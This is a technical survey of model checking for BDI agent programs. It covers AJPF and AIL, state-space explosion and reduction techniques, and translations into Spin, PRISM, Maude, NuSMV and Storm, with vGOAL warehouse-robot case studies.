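AJPF checks a program as AIL's interpreter runs it, so the result applies to the published language only if the interpreter follows that language's operational semantics. The original MCAPL project, which began in 2006, aimed for "provably correct" translations from existing languages. For GOAL, Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of the published semantics, with a different representation of actions, and acknowledge that they did not prove the two equivalent. They believe such proofs "would not represent an insurmountable amount of work". They consider verifying that the Java code implements the intended rules to be a significant task outside the scope of their work.

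This reply estimates the effort a proof would take but gives no evidence that it would succeed. It might fail, as it would for the SAAPL interpreter, which Dennis and Fisher say is not equivalent to the published semantics. They had added a rule for performing actions and let Java's thread scheduler decide which agent runs next. Judging by their titles, none of the publications listed on the MCAPL website in January 2026 contains the missing proof for GOAL.

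When several plans apply, AIL takes the first one unless the language or application overrides this default, so JPF has no choice to explore and never tries the other plans. GOAL's semantics allows the agent to choose any applicable rule. If the stacking rule comes first, a check of Hindriks's block-stacking program under AIL's default would never explore the runs in which the agent moves a block to the table needlessly. A property could therefore pass in AJPF and still fail on another GOAL interpreter that chooses differently. To cover every choice, the developer has to replace the default with a non-deterministic one, which adds states.

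The two languages may also differ in what an agent infers. A GOAL agent that believes "at the depot or at the customer's" and "not at the depot" also believes "at the customer's". By default, AIL uses Prolog-style rules, which cannot express the first belief directly, so the programmer would have to write a rule to derive the conclusion.

The missing proof matters less if the agent runs on the same AIL interpreter that checked it. A Gwendolen agent can do this because AIL also works without AJPF. If the interpreter settings are the same and the environment model is accurate, the agent behaves as it did in the check, even if the interpreter departs from the published semantics. But if someone checks a GOAL program with AIL and then runs it on a different GOAL platform, any difference between the two interpreters could mean that the verification result does not hold for the running program.

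In *Verifying heterogeneous multi-agent programs*, Doan, Yuan and colleagues translate agents written in different languages into a common agent language, meta-APL, and check the result with Maude, a tool that explores systems defined by rewriting rules. They prove that their translations from 3APL and from Jason, an implementation of AgentSpeak, are correct, a step that AIL's developers left unproved. Even with these proofs, the user has to trust that the platform running the original programs follows the published semantics.

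### The software in 2026

The software remains publicly available. In 2018 the code was on SourceForge, with examples from many of the group's papers. The website lists a 2023 book by Dennis and Fisher, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, and work from 2022 and 2023 on actions that take time and on agents that update their plans. The most recent listed study that uses AJPF, from 2024, is about agents that limit the personal data they collect. Most of the listed applications use Gwendolen or EASS, so anyone free to choose a language will find the most examples for those two.

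## State-space explosion and ways to reduce it

The courier has four states. Two couriers that work independently, each with its own parcel, can be in any combination of these, so they have 4 × 4 = 16 joint states. In general, n couriers have 4ⁿ joint states, which is 1,024 for five couriers and 1,048,576 for ten. This exponential growth is usually called state-space explosion.

Anything else a courier has to remember makes the growth steeper. Suppose each courier also tells the depot once, at any stage of the delivery, that its shift has begun, and remembers having done so. Each courier now has eight states instead of four, so ten couriers have 8¹⁰ joint states, which is over a billion and 1,024 times as many as before. *Logic Column 19* (2007), a survey of model checking for logics of time and knowledge, describes the same effect in programs, where the number of states grows exponentially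 with the number of variables.

Much of the growth comes from agents working at different speeds. If the grippers never slipped and all ten couriers acted at the same moment, they would always be at the same stage, and there would be four joint states instead of a million. Once grippers can slip, the couriers can be at different stages, and all the combinations become possible again.

In vGOAL, a language derived from GOAL, the interpreter originally updated the program's state as soon as any agent finished its action, while the model checker waited for all agents to finish. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in vGOAL for Verifiable Autonomous Decision-Making*, by Yang and Holvoet, makes the interpreter wait too, because changing the model checker instead would have enlarged the state space exponentially. As a result, fast agents are idle until the slowest one finishes. Splitting long actions into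 short ones reduces the waiting, and Yang and Holvoet expect this to add states only linearly, though they had not yet tested that.

The time a check takes is roughly the number of states multiplied by the time needed to compute each one. A technique that reduces one of these factors may not reduce the other.

### What the AJPF measurements found

Dennis and colleagues measured state-space growth in Gwendolen programs by adding agents one at a time. In the contract-net programs, which had up to six agents, a manager looked for agents to achieve one or two goals, and the property to verify was that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved. In the auction programs, several agents sent bids to an auctioneer, and the property was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won.

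In the more elaborate auctions, agents could form coalitions. With bids of 100, 150 and 200, the two lower bidders could pool their money and win with 250. In the most complicated version, an agent whose coalition lost stopped trusting its partner and looked for another. The number of states rose exponentially with the number of agents in both the contract-net and the auction programs. The totals were still small for model checking, with fewer than 500,000 states even in the slow examples.

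The property also affects the count. Dennis and colleagues checked six properties of a contract-net system with three agents and one goal, g:

| Property | States |
|---|---|
| Eventually agent 2 or agent 3 has the goal g | 79 |
| Eventually agent 2 or agent 3 has selected a plan for the goal g | 79 |
| Eventually g is true in the environment | 106 |
| Eventually the manager believes g | 152 |
| Whenever agent 2 has the goal g, it eventually performs g | 281 |
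| Whenever agent 3 has the goal of answering the manager, eventually agent 2 believes it has been awarded g or agent 3 performs the action a | 294 |

They conclude that the temporal part of a formula matters most and that it makes little difference whether the formula is about beliefs, goals or actions. AJPF's search method probably explains the order in the table. For an "eventually" property, AJPF abandons a branch as soon as the property comes true. An agent adopts the goal before g becomes true, and g becomes true before the manager believes it, so the searches for these properties stop progressively later. For a "whenever" property, the search can never stop early, because the condition might arise again. The property's automaton also has two states, so the search may have to store the same program state twice.

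### Why fewer states took longer

Dennis and colleagues also repeated an older experiment to see how much less efficient their more general design was. Two robots clear two pieces of rubbish from a five-by-five grid. One robot finds the rubbish and carries it to the other, which burns it. An earlier project had written the program in AgentSpeak and checked it in both Spin and JPF. Dennis and colleagues rewrote it in Gwendolen and checked the same property in AJPF. The last column below is the time divided by the number of states.

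| Checker | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spin, from AgentSpeak | 333,413 | 65 seconds | 0.0002 seconds |
| JPF, from AgentSpeak | 236,946 | 18 hours | 0.27 seconds |
| AJPF, from Gwendolen | 23,655 | 9 hours | 1.4 seconds |

AJPF explored about a fourteenth as many states as Spin but took 500 times as long, or about 7,000 times as long per state. One step in AJPF is normally a whole reasoning cycle, which keeps the number of states low, but JPF's virtual machine, itself a Java program, has to run the many interpreter instructions in each cycle.

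AJPF had a tenth as many states as the earlier JPF version but took five times as long on each, so the total time halved. Dennis and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since JPF itself had changed in the meantime, but they conclude that supporting many languages had not made checking slower than the old method for AgentSpeak alone.

If AJPF had needed half as many states for the robots, the check would still have taken about four and a half hours, so removing states may not be enough. To reduce the time spent on each state, Dennis and colleagues considered moving some operations from JPF's virtual machine to the ordinary one. They tried this for unification, the matching of variables in plans to particular values, but the first results were inconclusive.

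### A checker built on GOAL's own interpreter

A more radical way to save time per state is to do without a general-purpose model checker. In *Model checking agent programs by using the program interpreter*, Jongmans, Hindriks and Van Riemsdijk (2010) built a checker for GOAL around the existing GOAL interpreter. The interpreter computes the successors of each state, while the checker converts the property into a Büchi automaton, records visited states and searches for a violating run. States are generated as the search needs them, so the checker can report a violation without first building the whole transition system.

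CWI's *Model checking GOAL agents*, the abstract of a talk on this work, describes the idea as reusing existing agent technology instead of existing model checking tools. In AJPF, JPF has to follow the interpreter's Java instructions. The GOAL checker avoids this by working directly with the states the interpreter produces.

Jongmans and colleagues compared their checker with AIL and JPF and with a checker based on the rewriting tool Maude. Theirs was significantly faster than both, although it did nothing to reduce the number of states. The group behind AJPF did not dispute the result, even though Jongmans and colleagues were evaluating their own tool. Dennis and colleagues cite the study's conclusion that all the agent checkers built on existing model checkers were similarly slow, and they describe AJPF's performance as comparable to the Maude system's.

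The checker also avoids the mismatch possible with AIL's version of GOAL, because it shares an interpreter with the running program. But Yang and Holvoet point out that it handles only one agent and has limited ways to reduce the state space. A faster checker also only postpones the explosion, because each extra courier multiplies the number of states by four. A checker a thousand times faster could handle only about five more couriers in the same time.

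### Reductions built into AJPF

JPF can switch between agents after almost any instruction, and most of these switches make no difference to what the agents do. Suppose two couriers each need three internal steps to start up. The six steps can run in 20 orders, and there are 16 combinations of how far each courier has got. If each start-up is an atomic section, a stretch of code within which JPF may not switch or backtrack, only two orders and four combinations remain.

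Dennis and colleagues report that making the start-up phase atomic saved a lot of time, because JPF had been repeating it with the agents in different orders. They also use atomic sections inside the reasoning cycle. The method is safe only if nothing another agent does during the section could matter. If a courier checked that the depot door was free and went through it in one atomic section, the search would never find the run in which another courier reaches the door between the check and the move.

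**Ignoring irrelevant data.** JPF does the same work twice when two states differ only in an irrelevant detail. For example, if a courier counts its failed picks for a maintenance log, each failure changes the counter, so JPF cannot recognize that the program has otherwise returned to an earlier state. The developer can mark the counter so that JPF ignores it when comparing states.

Marking the wrong variable makes the result wrong. If the courier gives up after three failures, the failure counter affects its behaviour. With the counter marked, JPF would treat the state after one failure as already explored and never reach the third. It would wrongly report that the courier can fail for ever, and it would accept the false claim that the courier never gives up.

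To limit the search, AJPF tests the property only once per reasoning cycle, because the automaton may branch at each test and the search must then follow every branch. The Gwendolen courier delivered its parcel in its sixth cycle, so AJPF would test the property about six times along that run. Testing after each of the six stages of every cycle would take about 36 tests.

### Removing what the property does not depend on

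Before the check, property-based slicing removes code that cannot affect the property. For the couriers that tell the depot when their shift begins, a verifier can remove the message and the memory of having sent it if no other plan depends on the message and the property concerns only delivery. Each courier then has four states again instead of eight.

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues introduced the technique for AgentSpeak in the 2009 paper *Property-based slicing for agent verification*. Their algorithm traces dependencies between parts of the program and produces a smaller program that is stuttering-equivalent to the original. Roughly, if we consider only the parts of the state relevant to the property, the runs of the two programs differ only in how long they stay in the same state. This difference does not affect whether a temporal formula without a "next" operator is true. PSL has no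 such operator, so checking a correct slice gives the same result as checking the original program for any PSL property the slice was made for.

Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, in *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification*, developed a finer method for Gwendolen. The 2009 method either keeps a plan or removes all of it, and it ignores the order of steps within a plan. The new method works as follows:

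1. Draw a graph of the program, with links that show which step can follow which and which belief changes can affect which conditions. The graph includes what happens when a plan fails.
2. Remove everything that the agent cannot reach from its initial goals or from new information about its surroundings.
3. Mark each step that can change the truth of the property, either directly or by changing a belief that influences a later step of that kind.
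4. Replace the unmarked steps with "do nothing" and simplify the result.

Suppose the courier's plan for moving is "move, switch on the cabin light", and nothing depends on the light. The 2009 method has to keep the whole plan because moving matters for delivery, while the new method removes the step that switches on the light.

An agent may need a plan that does nothing. In Gwendolen, an agent that finds no suitable plan can get stuck in a loop in which it no longer perceives anything. A slicing tool that deleted the courier's do-nothing plan for failed picks would therefore change the courier's behaviour. Winikoff and colleagues remove empty plans only where this cannot happen. They found that the 2009 method removed plans it should have kept, including, in one of their examples, a plan needed to end a repeated attempt at a goal.

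They tried both methods on two programs. The first was a cruise control with nine plans, and the property was that the car accelerates only when the agent believes it is safe. The check took 12.4 seconds on the full program, 5.1 after the old method and 5.3 after the new one. The second program had 35 plans and controlled a group of satellites. The property was that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken. Each method left 24 plans. The old method made no difference to the checking time, while the new one cut the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670 and the time from about 38 minutes to 27.

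The gain therefore came from shortening plans rather than reducing their number. It is useful but modest, since adding a single agent may return a program with 42% fewer states to its old size. The results also cover only one property on each of two programs, which is little basis for predicting how much another program would benefit.

Winikoff and colleagues automated only the graph construction and the marking, and transformed and simplified the programs by hand. They explain why each step should be sound, but leave a full proof to future work. They also assume that the environment's behaviour does not depend on how many times an action has been performed. If a lift door jammed after a hundred uses, for example, removing a few uses that seemed irrelevant could change whether it jammed.

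### Exploring one order instead of all of them

An agent with the goal "door locked and lights off" can lock the door and switch off the lights in either order with the same result. If the property being checked does not depend on the intermediate states, partial-order reduction lets a model checker explore only one order. With ten such tasks, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished tasks, but a search that follows a single order passes through only 11 of them.

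This reduction can save even more with several agents. Suppose a property concerns only one of ten couriers, none of the grippers ever slips, and the couriers do not affect each other. The search can let the other nine finish first and then follow the remaining one. Each courier takes three steps, so the search visits 31 states instead of 1,048,576. The saving shrinks if the grippers can slip, because one of the nine might then keep failing forever, and the checker has to explore what the tenth does meanwhile.

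JPF's own partial-order reduction works on Java instructions, combining sequences whose effects stay within one thread. Moving and dropping a parcel change an environment that all the agents share, so JPF cannot combine the instructions for these actions even when the couriers' deliveries are independent. A person may know that the deliveries are independent, but JPF cannot determine this from the instructions.

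To identify which of an agent's actions are independent, a checker needs a definition of independence in terms of beliefs and goals. Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2012) provide one in *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs*. They argue that existing algorithms for slicing and partial-order reduction cannot be applied directly to agents, because an agent's state differs too much from that of an ordinary program. They therefore adapted the definitions behind both techniques and based them on the same relations, so that a checker using both can share code and save computation. They implemented the techniques for GOAL and found gains similar to those in traditional model checking. This is good evidence that the techniques work for agents, but users cannot predict from it how much a particular program will benefit. For example, if every action uses up part of the same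 battery charge, the actions all affect one another, and the checker may be unable to skip any of their possible orderings.

### Treating identical agents as interchangeable

If ten couriers run the same program, it usually doesn't matter which of them is holding a parcel. What matters is how many are in each of the four states. A checker could therefore store one representative for all the joint states with the same four numbers. For n couriers, there are (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/6 such cases:

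| Couriers | Joint states | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 286 |

The number of cases no longer grows exponentially, and a hundred couriers give only 176,851. The property being checked must also treat the couriers alike, as "all couriers eventually believe they have delivered" does. If a property singles out one courier, the checker can track that courier separately and treat the other nine as interchangeable, which gives 4 × 220 = 880 cases.

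Dennis and colleagues describe no symmetry reduction for AJPF, and the 2010 GOAL checker handles only one agent, so it has no identical agents to exchange. The nearest example is in MCMAS, which checks models of multi-agent systems rather than agent programs. Cohen, Dam and colleagues added a symmetry reduction to MCMAS that treats data values, rather than agents, as interchangeable. It gave exponential savings in time and memory when they checked security properties of the NSPK authentication protocol.

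Symmetry reduction would also have been of little direct use in the AJPF experiments. The bidders in the basic auction run the same plans but offer different amounts, so exchanging two of them can change who wins. The contract-net agents differ in which tasks they can perform. A fleet of identical delivery robots would be a better candidate, provided that the program does not give priority to the lowest-numbered robot.

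### Recognising a hopeless check and making it smaller

The easiest way to tell whether a check is feasible is to start with one agent, add a second and a third, and record the number of states and the time for each. For the couriers, the counts would be 4, 16 and 64, so the user could predict about a million states for ten. The satellite program took about 0.02 seconds per state. At that speed, checking ten couriers would take about six hours, but at the robots' 1.4 seconds per state it would take 17 days. If the predicted time is months, a faster computer is unlikely to help for long.

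Sometimes model checking never finishes, even for a single agent. The first thing to look for is data that grows without limit, such as a counter, a clock or a record of every message sent, because no other reduction will help while the number of states is infinite. If the data never influences a decision, the user can tell JPF to ignore it. If it does, the program needs to limit it, for example by having a courier stop counting at three.

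The next candidate for removal is anything the property does not mention, including sensor inputs, extra goals and the plans that serve them. *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) presents a tool that removes user-selected variables from a model of a multi-agent system without first generating the full state space. A developer can simplify an agent program by hand in a similar way. Suppose the courier picks up a parcel only when its battery is charged. If the developer removes the battery and lets the courier either pick up the parcel or wait, the simpler program can do everything the original could, and possibly more. A property that holds on all runs of the simpler program therefore holds on all runs of the original. But a counterexample may be one of the added runs, so the verifier has to check that the original program can also produce it.

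Splitting a conjunctive property also helps. A program satisfies "φ and ψ" exactly when it satisfies both φ and ψ, so checking them separately gives the same answer. Each check is likely to need a simpler automaton, and slicing can remove more of the program when the property mentions less.

With several agents, it is most valuable to know whether they affect each other. If couriers don't, a property of a single courier can be verified by checking one courier, which has four states, and the result applies to any number of them. If they compete for a depot door, the result for one courier may not apply when there are more, and a successful check with three couriers does not prove anything about ten without a further argument.

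When a program has a modest number of states but each takes a long time to process, it makes more sense to use a different checker than to change the program. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013) extended AJPF to export its models to Spin partly for this reason.

When the user has to stop a search early, any genuine counterexample already found still shows that the program violates the property. Without one, the property remains unproved, even if the checker has visited millions of states.

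## Translating agent programs for general-purpose model checkers

General-purpose model checkers such as Spin, PRISM, NuSMV and Storm read a description of states and transitions. They do not have to run an agent interpreter, which makes AJPF slow, and their developers have spent years making the search fast. Some also accept richer properties: NuSMV checks the branching-time logic CTL, and PRISM and Storm check its probabilistic variant, PCTL.

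None of these tools has beliefs, goals or plans in its input language. Someone has to translate the agent program, and the checker's result applies to the program only if the translation has the same runs. If the translation leaves out a run, the checker may pass a property that the program violates. For example, if the translator forgot that the courier's pick can fail, the translated courier would satisfy ◇B(delivered). Adding a run usually does less harm. If the property has to hold on every run, an added run can only cause a false alarm, but if the property claims that some run exists, as CTL's ∃◇ does, an added run can make a false claim pass.

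### AgentSpeak(F) to Promela

Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2003) defined AgentSpeak(F), a variation of the original AgentSpeak, and showed how to translate its programs into Promela for Spin. The user writes the property in a simplified BDI logic, and a second translation turns it into a linear-time formula that Spin accepts. They tried the method on a simulated auction.

Translation is difficult because the Promela code has to reproduce the agent's interpreter as well as its plans. The courier's three rules would be easy to write in Promela, but the code also has to represent how an AgentSpeak agent selects an event, finds a plan for it and stores the intention.

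*Model Checking of vGOAL* objects that the method verifies an abstract version of the system instead of the implementation. It also calls the method inefficient, which is hard to reconcile with the rubbish-collecting robots example, where Spin took about a minute and AJPF took nine hours. The first objection is stronger. If the Promela code handles events in a different order from the interpreter that runs the agent, Spin is checking a different program from the one that runs, however quickly it finishes.

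### Two stages: AJPF builds the graph, another tool checks it

The two-stage method leaves the interpreting to AJPF and exports only the result. Dennis and colleagues took the idea from Hunter and colleagues, who had used JPF to build Promela models of programs in Brahms, another agent language. It works as follows:

1. The verifier chooses the basic formulas that matter, such as B(courier, delivered).
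2. AJPF explores every branch of the program with its own property check switched off.
3. JPF gives each state a number. A listener records the numbers, the transitions between them and the truth value of each chosen formula in each state.
4. AJPF writes this graph to a file in the language of Spin or PRISM.

The file contains no plans or intentions. In Promela, each state becomes a label, followed by commands that set the truth values and a jump to the next state. If the courier's pick succeeds nine times in ten, the PRISM line for its first state would look like this:

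`[] state=0 -> 0.9:(state'=1) & (delivered'=false) + 0.1:(state'=0) & (delivered'=false);`

This last translation is so simple that it leaves little room for error. AJPF's own search already worked on the same kind of graph, so the export makes the model hardly any less faithful to the program. It is harder to establish whether AIL's interpreter matches the published language, and for GOAL this remains an open question. The export also adds a second tool that a certifier may want to examine.

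Dennis and colleagues tested the translation to Spin on the satellite leader by checking that the leader never believes something bad has happened. They made this property harder to check by adding assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | AJPF alone | AJPF generates the graph | Spin checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 1 | 13 min 9 s | 13 min 4 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 15 min 27 s | 15 min 30 s | 7 s |
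| 3 | 18 min 19 s | 18 min 18 s | 11 s |
| 4 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 5 | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

In the last case, AJPF ran out of stack memory while building the property's automaton, but Spin built it without difficulty. For the other five properties, the two methods took almost the same time. *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Dennis, Fisher and Webster, found the export slightly faster, while the later account found it slightly slower. The gap was never more than 70 seconds, so speed is no reason to prefer either method for checking a single property.

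The saving comes from reusing the graph. AJPF took about 80 minutes to check the first five properties separately. The graph for the last property records every formula that appears in the others, so a verifier could generate this graph once in 22 minutes and have Spin check all six properties in about another minute.

Generation time doubled in the third column, even though AJPF wasn't checking any temporal property, because it had to track additional basic formulas in two virtual machines. A verifier should therefore list every formula that the planned properties need, and no others, since adding a missing one later means generating the graph again.

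An exported graph meant for several properties has to be complete, so AJPF can no longer abandon branches early, and slicing becomes harder to use.

For PRISM, AJPF also has to record probabilities. JPF can branch on a random choice but does not normally record the probability of each branch. Dennis and colleagues added a Java class called Choice, which holds a list of options with their probabilities. In a normal run, the class picks one option at random. In JPF, it creates one branch per option and labels each with its probability. The same environment code can therefore be used to run the agent and to check it.

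The method was tested on unmanned-aircraft programs with 16 to 408 states. AJPF took 1 to 19 seconds to generate the graphs, and PRISM took 1.3 seconds every time. Almost all of PRISM's time was fixed overhead, so these programs are too small to show how the method scales.

An example in the earlier paper is more informative than the evasion probability of 0.9, which only repeated the radar's reliability. In that example, a navigation system might tell the aircraft to land or change heading, and the probability of an evasive manoeuvre when a collision was expected fell to 0.3. Probabilistic checking is meant to find values like this, which result from how the agent's plans interact with the environment and are not entered by the user.

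### Meta-APL: the strategy as part of the program

An agent's deliberation strategy determines, for example, whether the vacuum cleaner's plans run one at a time or interleave. In AIL, the developer writes the strategy in Java. Doan and colleagues translate other agent languages into a common language, Meta-APL, where the programmer can write the strategy as rules alongside the agent's plans.

Meta-APL has object rules, which propose plans on the basis of the agent's beliefs, goals or events, and meta-rules, which act on the agent's own plans and mental state. A meta-rule can adopt a proposed plan as an intention, delete a finished one or schedule one for execution. In each cycle, the agent senses its environment, applies its sets of rules in order until no more apply, and executes one step of every scheduled plan. One of the meta-rules for Jason reads:

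not scheduled(_), executable-intention(i) → schedule(i)

In words, if the agent has not yet scheduled anything in this cycle and intention i can run, it schedules i. When several intentions can run, the agent may schedule any of them, so the checker has to explore each choice. To make the vacuum cleaner run its plans one at a time, a programmer could leave the cleaning plans as they are and change the rule for adopting intentions so that it applies only when the agent has none.

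Doan and colleagues prove that their translations of Jason and 3APL programs are weakly bisimilar to the originals. This means that if either program can take an action, the other can too, perhaps after some internal steps, and the two still match afterwards. The researchers compare the agents' beliefs and unfinished intentions, plus Jason's events or 3APL's goals, at the start of each cycle.

Weak bisimilarity alone would allow one program to take internal steps forever while the other took none, so an "eventually" property could be true of one and false of the other. The proof avoids this by matching whole cycles. A Jason agent makes at most three choices in a cycle (an event, a plan and an intention), and its translation makes the same choices. For 3APL, the choices are a rule for adopting a plan, a rule for revising one and an intention to execute.

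A second translation converts meta-APL into Maude, whose linear-time model checker then searches the reachable states. The semantics of meta-APL is written in about 300 lines of Maude, which would not need to change to support a new agent language. Unlike a propositional checker such as NuSMV, Maude can work directly with rules that contain variables, but the number of reachable states must still be finite. The proofs cover the translation into meta-APL but not the one from meta-APL into Maude.

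As a test, Doan and colleagues rewrote one of the two rubbish-collecting robots in 3APL and left the other in Jason. All six properties they checked were true. Checking one of them took 362 seconds when the rubbish could be anywhere on the grid and 1.8 seconds when its position was fixed. The slower time is about a ninetieth of AJPF's nine hours, but they took the AJPF time from an earlier paper, which used a Gwendolen version of the program. Different hardware is unlikely to explain such a large difference, though the exact ratio means little. They expected GOAL to be easy to translate and left it for future work.

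Researchers have also encoded BDI programs as bigraphs, graphs that record how objects are nested and how they are linked. As in Maude, rewriting rules describe the agent's steps, and a model checker such as PRISM can then analyze the resulting transition system.

### vGOAL: generating the graph from the program

vGOAL keeps GOAL's way of choosing actions from beliefs and goals but handles several agents that exchange messages. Each agent has a queue of goals and works on the first. Every variable has a finite range, and no rule may depend on its own negation. With these restrictions, the rules determine exactly what an agent believes and may do in each state.

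In *Model Checking of vGOAL*, Yang and Holvoet describe how to generate the transition system:

1. Start with each agent's initial beliefs and first goal.
2. For each new state, run vGOAL's decision procedure, the same code that the interpreter uses, to find every agent's possible actions and their outcomes.
3. Combine the agents' outcomes in every possible way. If one robot's move can succeed or fail and so can another's, the state has four successors.
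4. On reaching a known state again, reuse the stored successors, but change the goal where an agent has moved on to the next one in its queue.
5. Stop when there is nothing left to explore. A state in which no agent has a goal is final.

The translator then writes the graph as an input file for NuSMV. For Storm, it also multiplies the probabilities of the action outcomes in each transition and rescales the products so that the probabilities of the transitions out of each state add up to one.

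This rescaling matters when a program leaves the choice between actions open. An action without a stated probability counts as 1, so two such actions in the same state each get probability one half. If the interpreter always takes the first action, Storm's results describe a different agent from the one that runs. The printed algorithms also contain two errors that a reimplementation would need to correct. The search for final states runs through a list that is still empty, and the total used for rescaling is never reset between states.

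Yang and Holvoet claim that the generated graph is bisimilar to the program, in the stronger sense that the two match at every step. The claim depends on what counts as a state. A vGOAL state contains each agent's beliefs and current goal but not the rest of its goal queue. Suppose a courier has to deliver two parcels to Ann and then one to Bob. The state "at the depot, holding a parcel, current goal Ann" occurs during both deliveries to Ann. The next goal is Ann again after the first delivery and Bob after the second. The algorithm attaches both continuations to the same state, so the graph contains a run in which the courier delivers to Ann forever.

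The program has no such run. The proof gives a detailed argument that every run of the program appears in the graph, but justifies the converse only "by symmetry", which misses cases like this one. If a safety property passes, the result can still be trusted, because extra runs can only add violations. A claim that some run reaches the end without an error is less reliable, because the run the checker finds may be one of the extra ones.

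### Three robots in a warehouse

The case study is a logistics system in which three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off station. A fourth agent manages access to locations so that two robots never occupy the same one. Each robot can move, pick, drop and charge, and each action can fail. Some failures are harmless, but a failure in a robot's movement software crashes the system. The safety requirements are that robots keep their batteries charged and stay in permitted locations.

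Yang and Holvoet ran the checks on a laptop, giving each robot one, two or three deliveries. These are the smallest case, one of the middle ones and the largest:

| Deliveries per robot | States | Generation for NuSMV | NuSMV check | Storm check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,799 | 90 s | 1.7 s | 7.0 s |
| 2 | 22,572 | 6,320 s | 225 s | 348 s |
| 3 | 45,743 | 25,023 s | 1,461 s | 2,153 s |

Generation is the bottleneck. In the largest case, it took almost seven of the seven hours and twenty minutes that the NuSMV route needed. Doubling the generator's speed would have saved about three and a half hours, compared with 12 minutes for doubling the checker's. Generation also slowed from 0.05 to 0.55 seconds per state as the graph grew. Established checkers reduce the time spent searching the graph, but generating it still requires running the agents' decision procedure, as it did when AJPF generated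 graphs for Spin.

The checking times are also long for tools that can handle hundreds of millions of states. A likely reason is that NuSMV is a symbolic checker, which gets its speed from representing large sets of states with compact formulas. A file that lists every state separately leaves little to compress. Dennis and colleagues saw the same problem with their own exports and hoped to produce files that symbolic checkers could exploit.

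One of the two properties in the experiment is misstated. Yang and Holvoet want to establish that some run reaches a final state without any error. The PCTL formula expresses this, but the CTL formula, EG(non-error → EF final), also accepts a system that can finish only by passing through an error and recovering. The correct version is E[non-error U (non-error ∧ final)]. The mistake hardly affects the timings, but anyone verifying a system should not copy the original formula.

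The paper offers a faster way to search large systems for errors. The method checks each robot alone with all its different goals, then all three robots together with one goal each, in every combination. In the largest case, this replaced one check of 45,743 states with eleven checks totalling about 24,000 states, and cut the time from over seven hours to 25 minutes. Any error found this way is a fault in the program, but finding none does not prove the program correct, because the method leaves some situations unchecked, such as a robot starting its second delivery with a low battery while another is still on its first.

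Yang and Holvoet (2025), in *Efficient Model Checking with Semantically-Equivalent Models for vGOAL*, describe a faster generator that avoids recomputing the successors of known states. By their analysis, the work grows with the number of states, rather than with the number of states times the number of goals as before. The old dependence on goals can explain only part of the slowdown above, since the goals tripled while the time per state rose elevenfold. They report improvements in all 30 scenarios but publish no times, and generation still takes longer than checking.

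They also observe that the number of states stops growing once agents have enough goals. A state is defined by the agents' beliefs and current goals, and the robots have only two different delivery goals, so lengthening the queue of goals eventually produces no new states.

### When the checker waited and the robots did not

The vGOAL interpreter and the graph generator share the code that computes a single agent's next step, but originally only the generator waited for every agent to finish its action. In 2025, Yang and Holvoet showed how this difference could change the outcome.

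Their example has two robots heading for the same place. Robot 1 goes from location 1 to location 5 by way of location 2, and robot 2 goes from location 3 to location 5 by way of location 4. The first to ask for location 5 gets it, and robot 1 has priority if both ask at once. Suppose robot 2 is faster:

| Event | In the checked model | In the original interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Both robots set off | same decision | same decision |
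| Robot 2 reaches location 4 | no new decision yet | robot 2 asks for location 5 and gets it |
| Robot 1 reaches location 2 | both ask at once, and robot 1 gets it | location 5 is no longer available |

In the model, robot 1 wins every time both moves succeed. A verifier could therefore prove that robot 2 never enters location 5 first as long as neither robot fails, even though this can happen in the warehouse. Translation errors are dangerous when, as here, the model lacks a run that the program has. The equivalence proof could not reveal this error because it compares the graph with vGOAL's semantics on paper and does not cover how the interpreter waits for real robots.

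Yang and Holvoet made the interpreter wait too, so each step takes as long as its slowest action. If one robot's move takes three units of time and another's takes two, the second robot is idle for one unit, and a third robot that needs a location may have to wait for both.

To shorten the waits, they divided the warehouse's open area into nine smaller ones, which split long journeys into short moves. In the longest run the checker generated, the time spent on moves fell from 26 units to 17. The number of states rose from 1,186 to 2,635, and checking time rose from 41 seconds to 219.

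Yang and Holvoet calculated these times from the model and did not measure them on robots. Both times assume the repaired interpreter, so they show how much the finer map helps but not how much the robots slowed down when they started waiting for each other. One comparison also cannot establish how the number of states grows with finer maps. They leave wider experiments and a study of larger systems to future work. They do not discuss the risk that a robot goes silent and reports neither success nor failure. An interpreter that waits for every agent will then hold up the whole fleet, unless the programmer adds a time limit.

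### Which route to choose

An existing program's language usually determines which translation to use, since moving the program to another language first adds a second one that someone has to justify. For a new program, the property to be verified matters more than the language.

| Situation | Route | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Gwendolen program, one linear-time property | AJPF alone | Exporting saves no time unless AJPF cannot build the property's automaton |
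| Gwendolen program, several linear-time properties | AJPF, then Spin | List all the basic formulas before generating the graph |
| Gwendolen program, unreliable sensors or actuators | AJPF, then PRISM | The answer depends on the probabilities in the environment model; published tests stop at 408 states |
| Jason and 3APL agents, separately or together | Meta-APL, then Maude | Linear-time properties only; no proof for the step into Maude |
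| Existing AgentSpeak(F) program | Promela, then Spin | The Promela code has to reproduce the interpreter's behaviour |
| New program with several agents, CTL properties | vGOAL, then NuSMV | Use the repaired interpreter; generation may take hours |
| New program with several agents, probabilities | vGOAL, then Storm | Open choices become equal chances |

Whichever route they take, verifiers can test the translation with little effort. They can write a small program with a known timing-dependent fault, such as the two-robot example above, and confirm that the checker finds it. They can also run the real interpreter many times, record the states it passes through and look for each recorded run in the generated graph. A run missing from the graph shows that the translation is wrong.

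## Modelling the environment and interpreting the result

The courier picks up a parcel only if it believes it is at the depot, and on a real robot that belief comes from a sensor. In model checking, an environment model supplies the percepts instead, and so determines which runs the checker explores. Without percepts the courier would never act, so any claim that it never does something wrong would pass.

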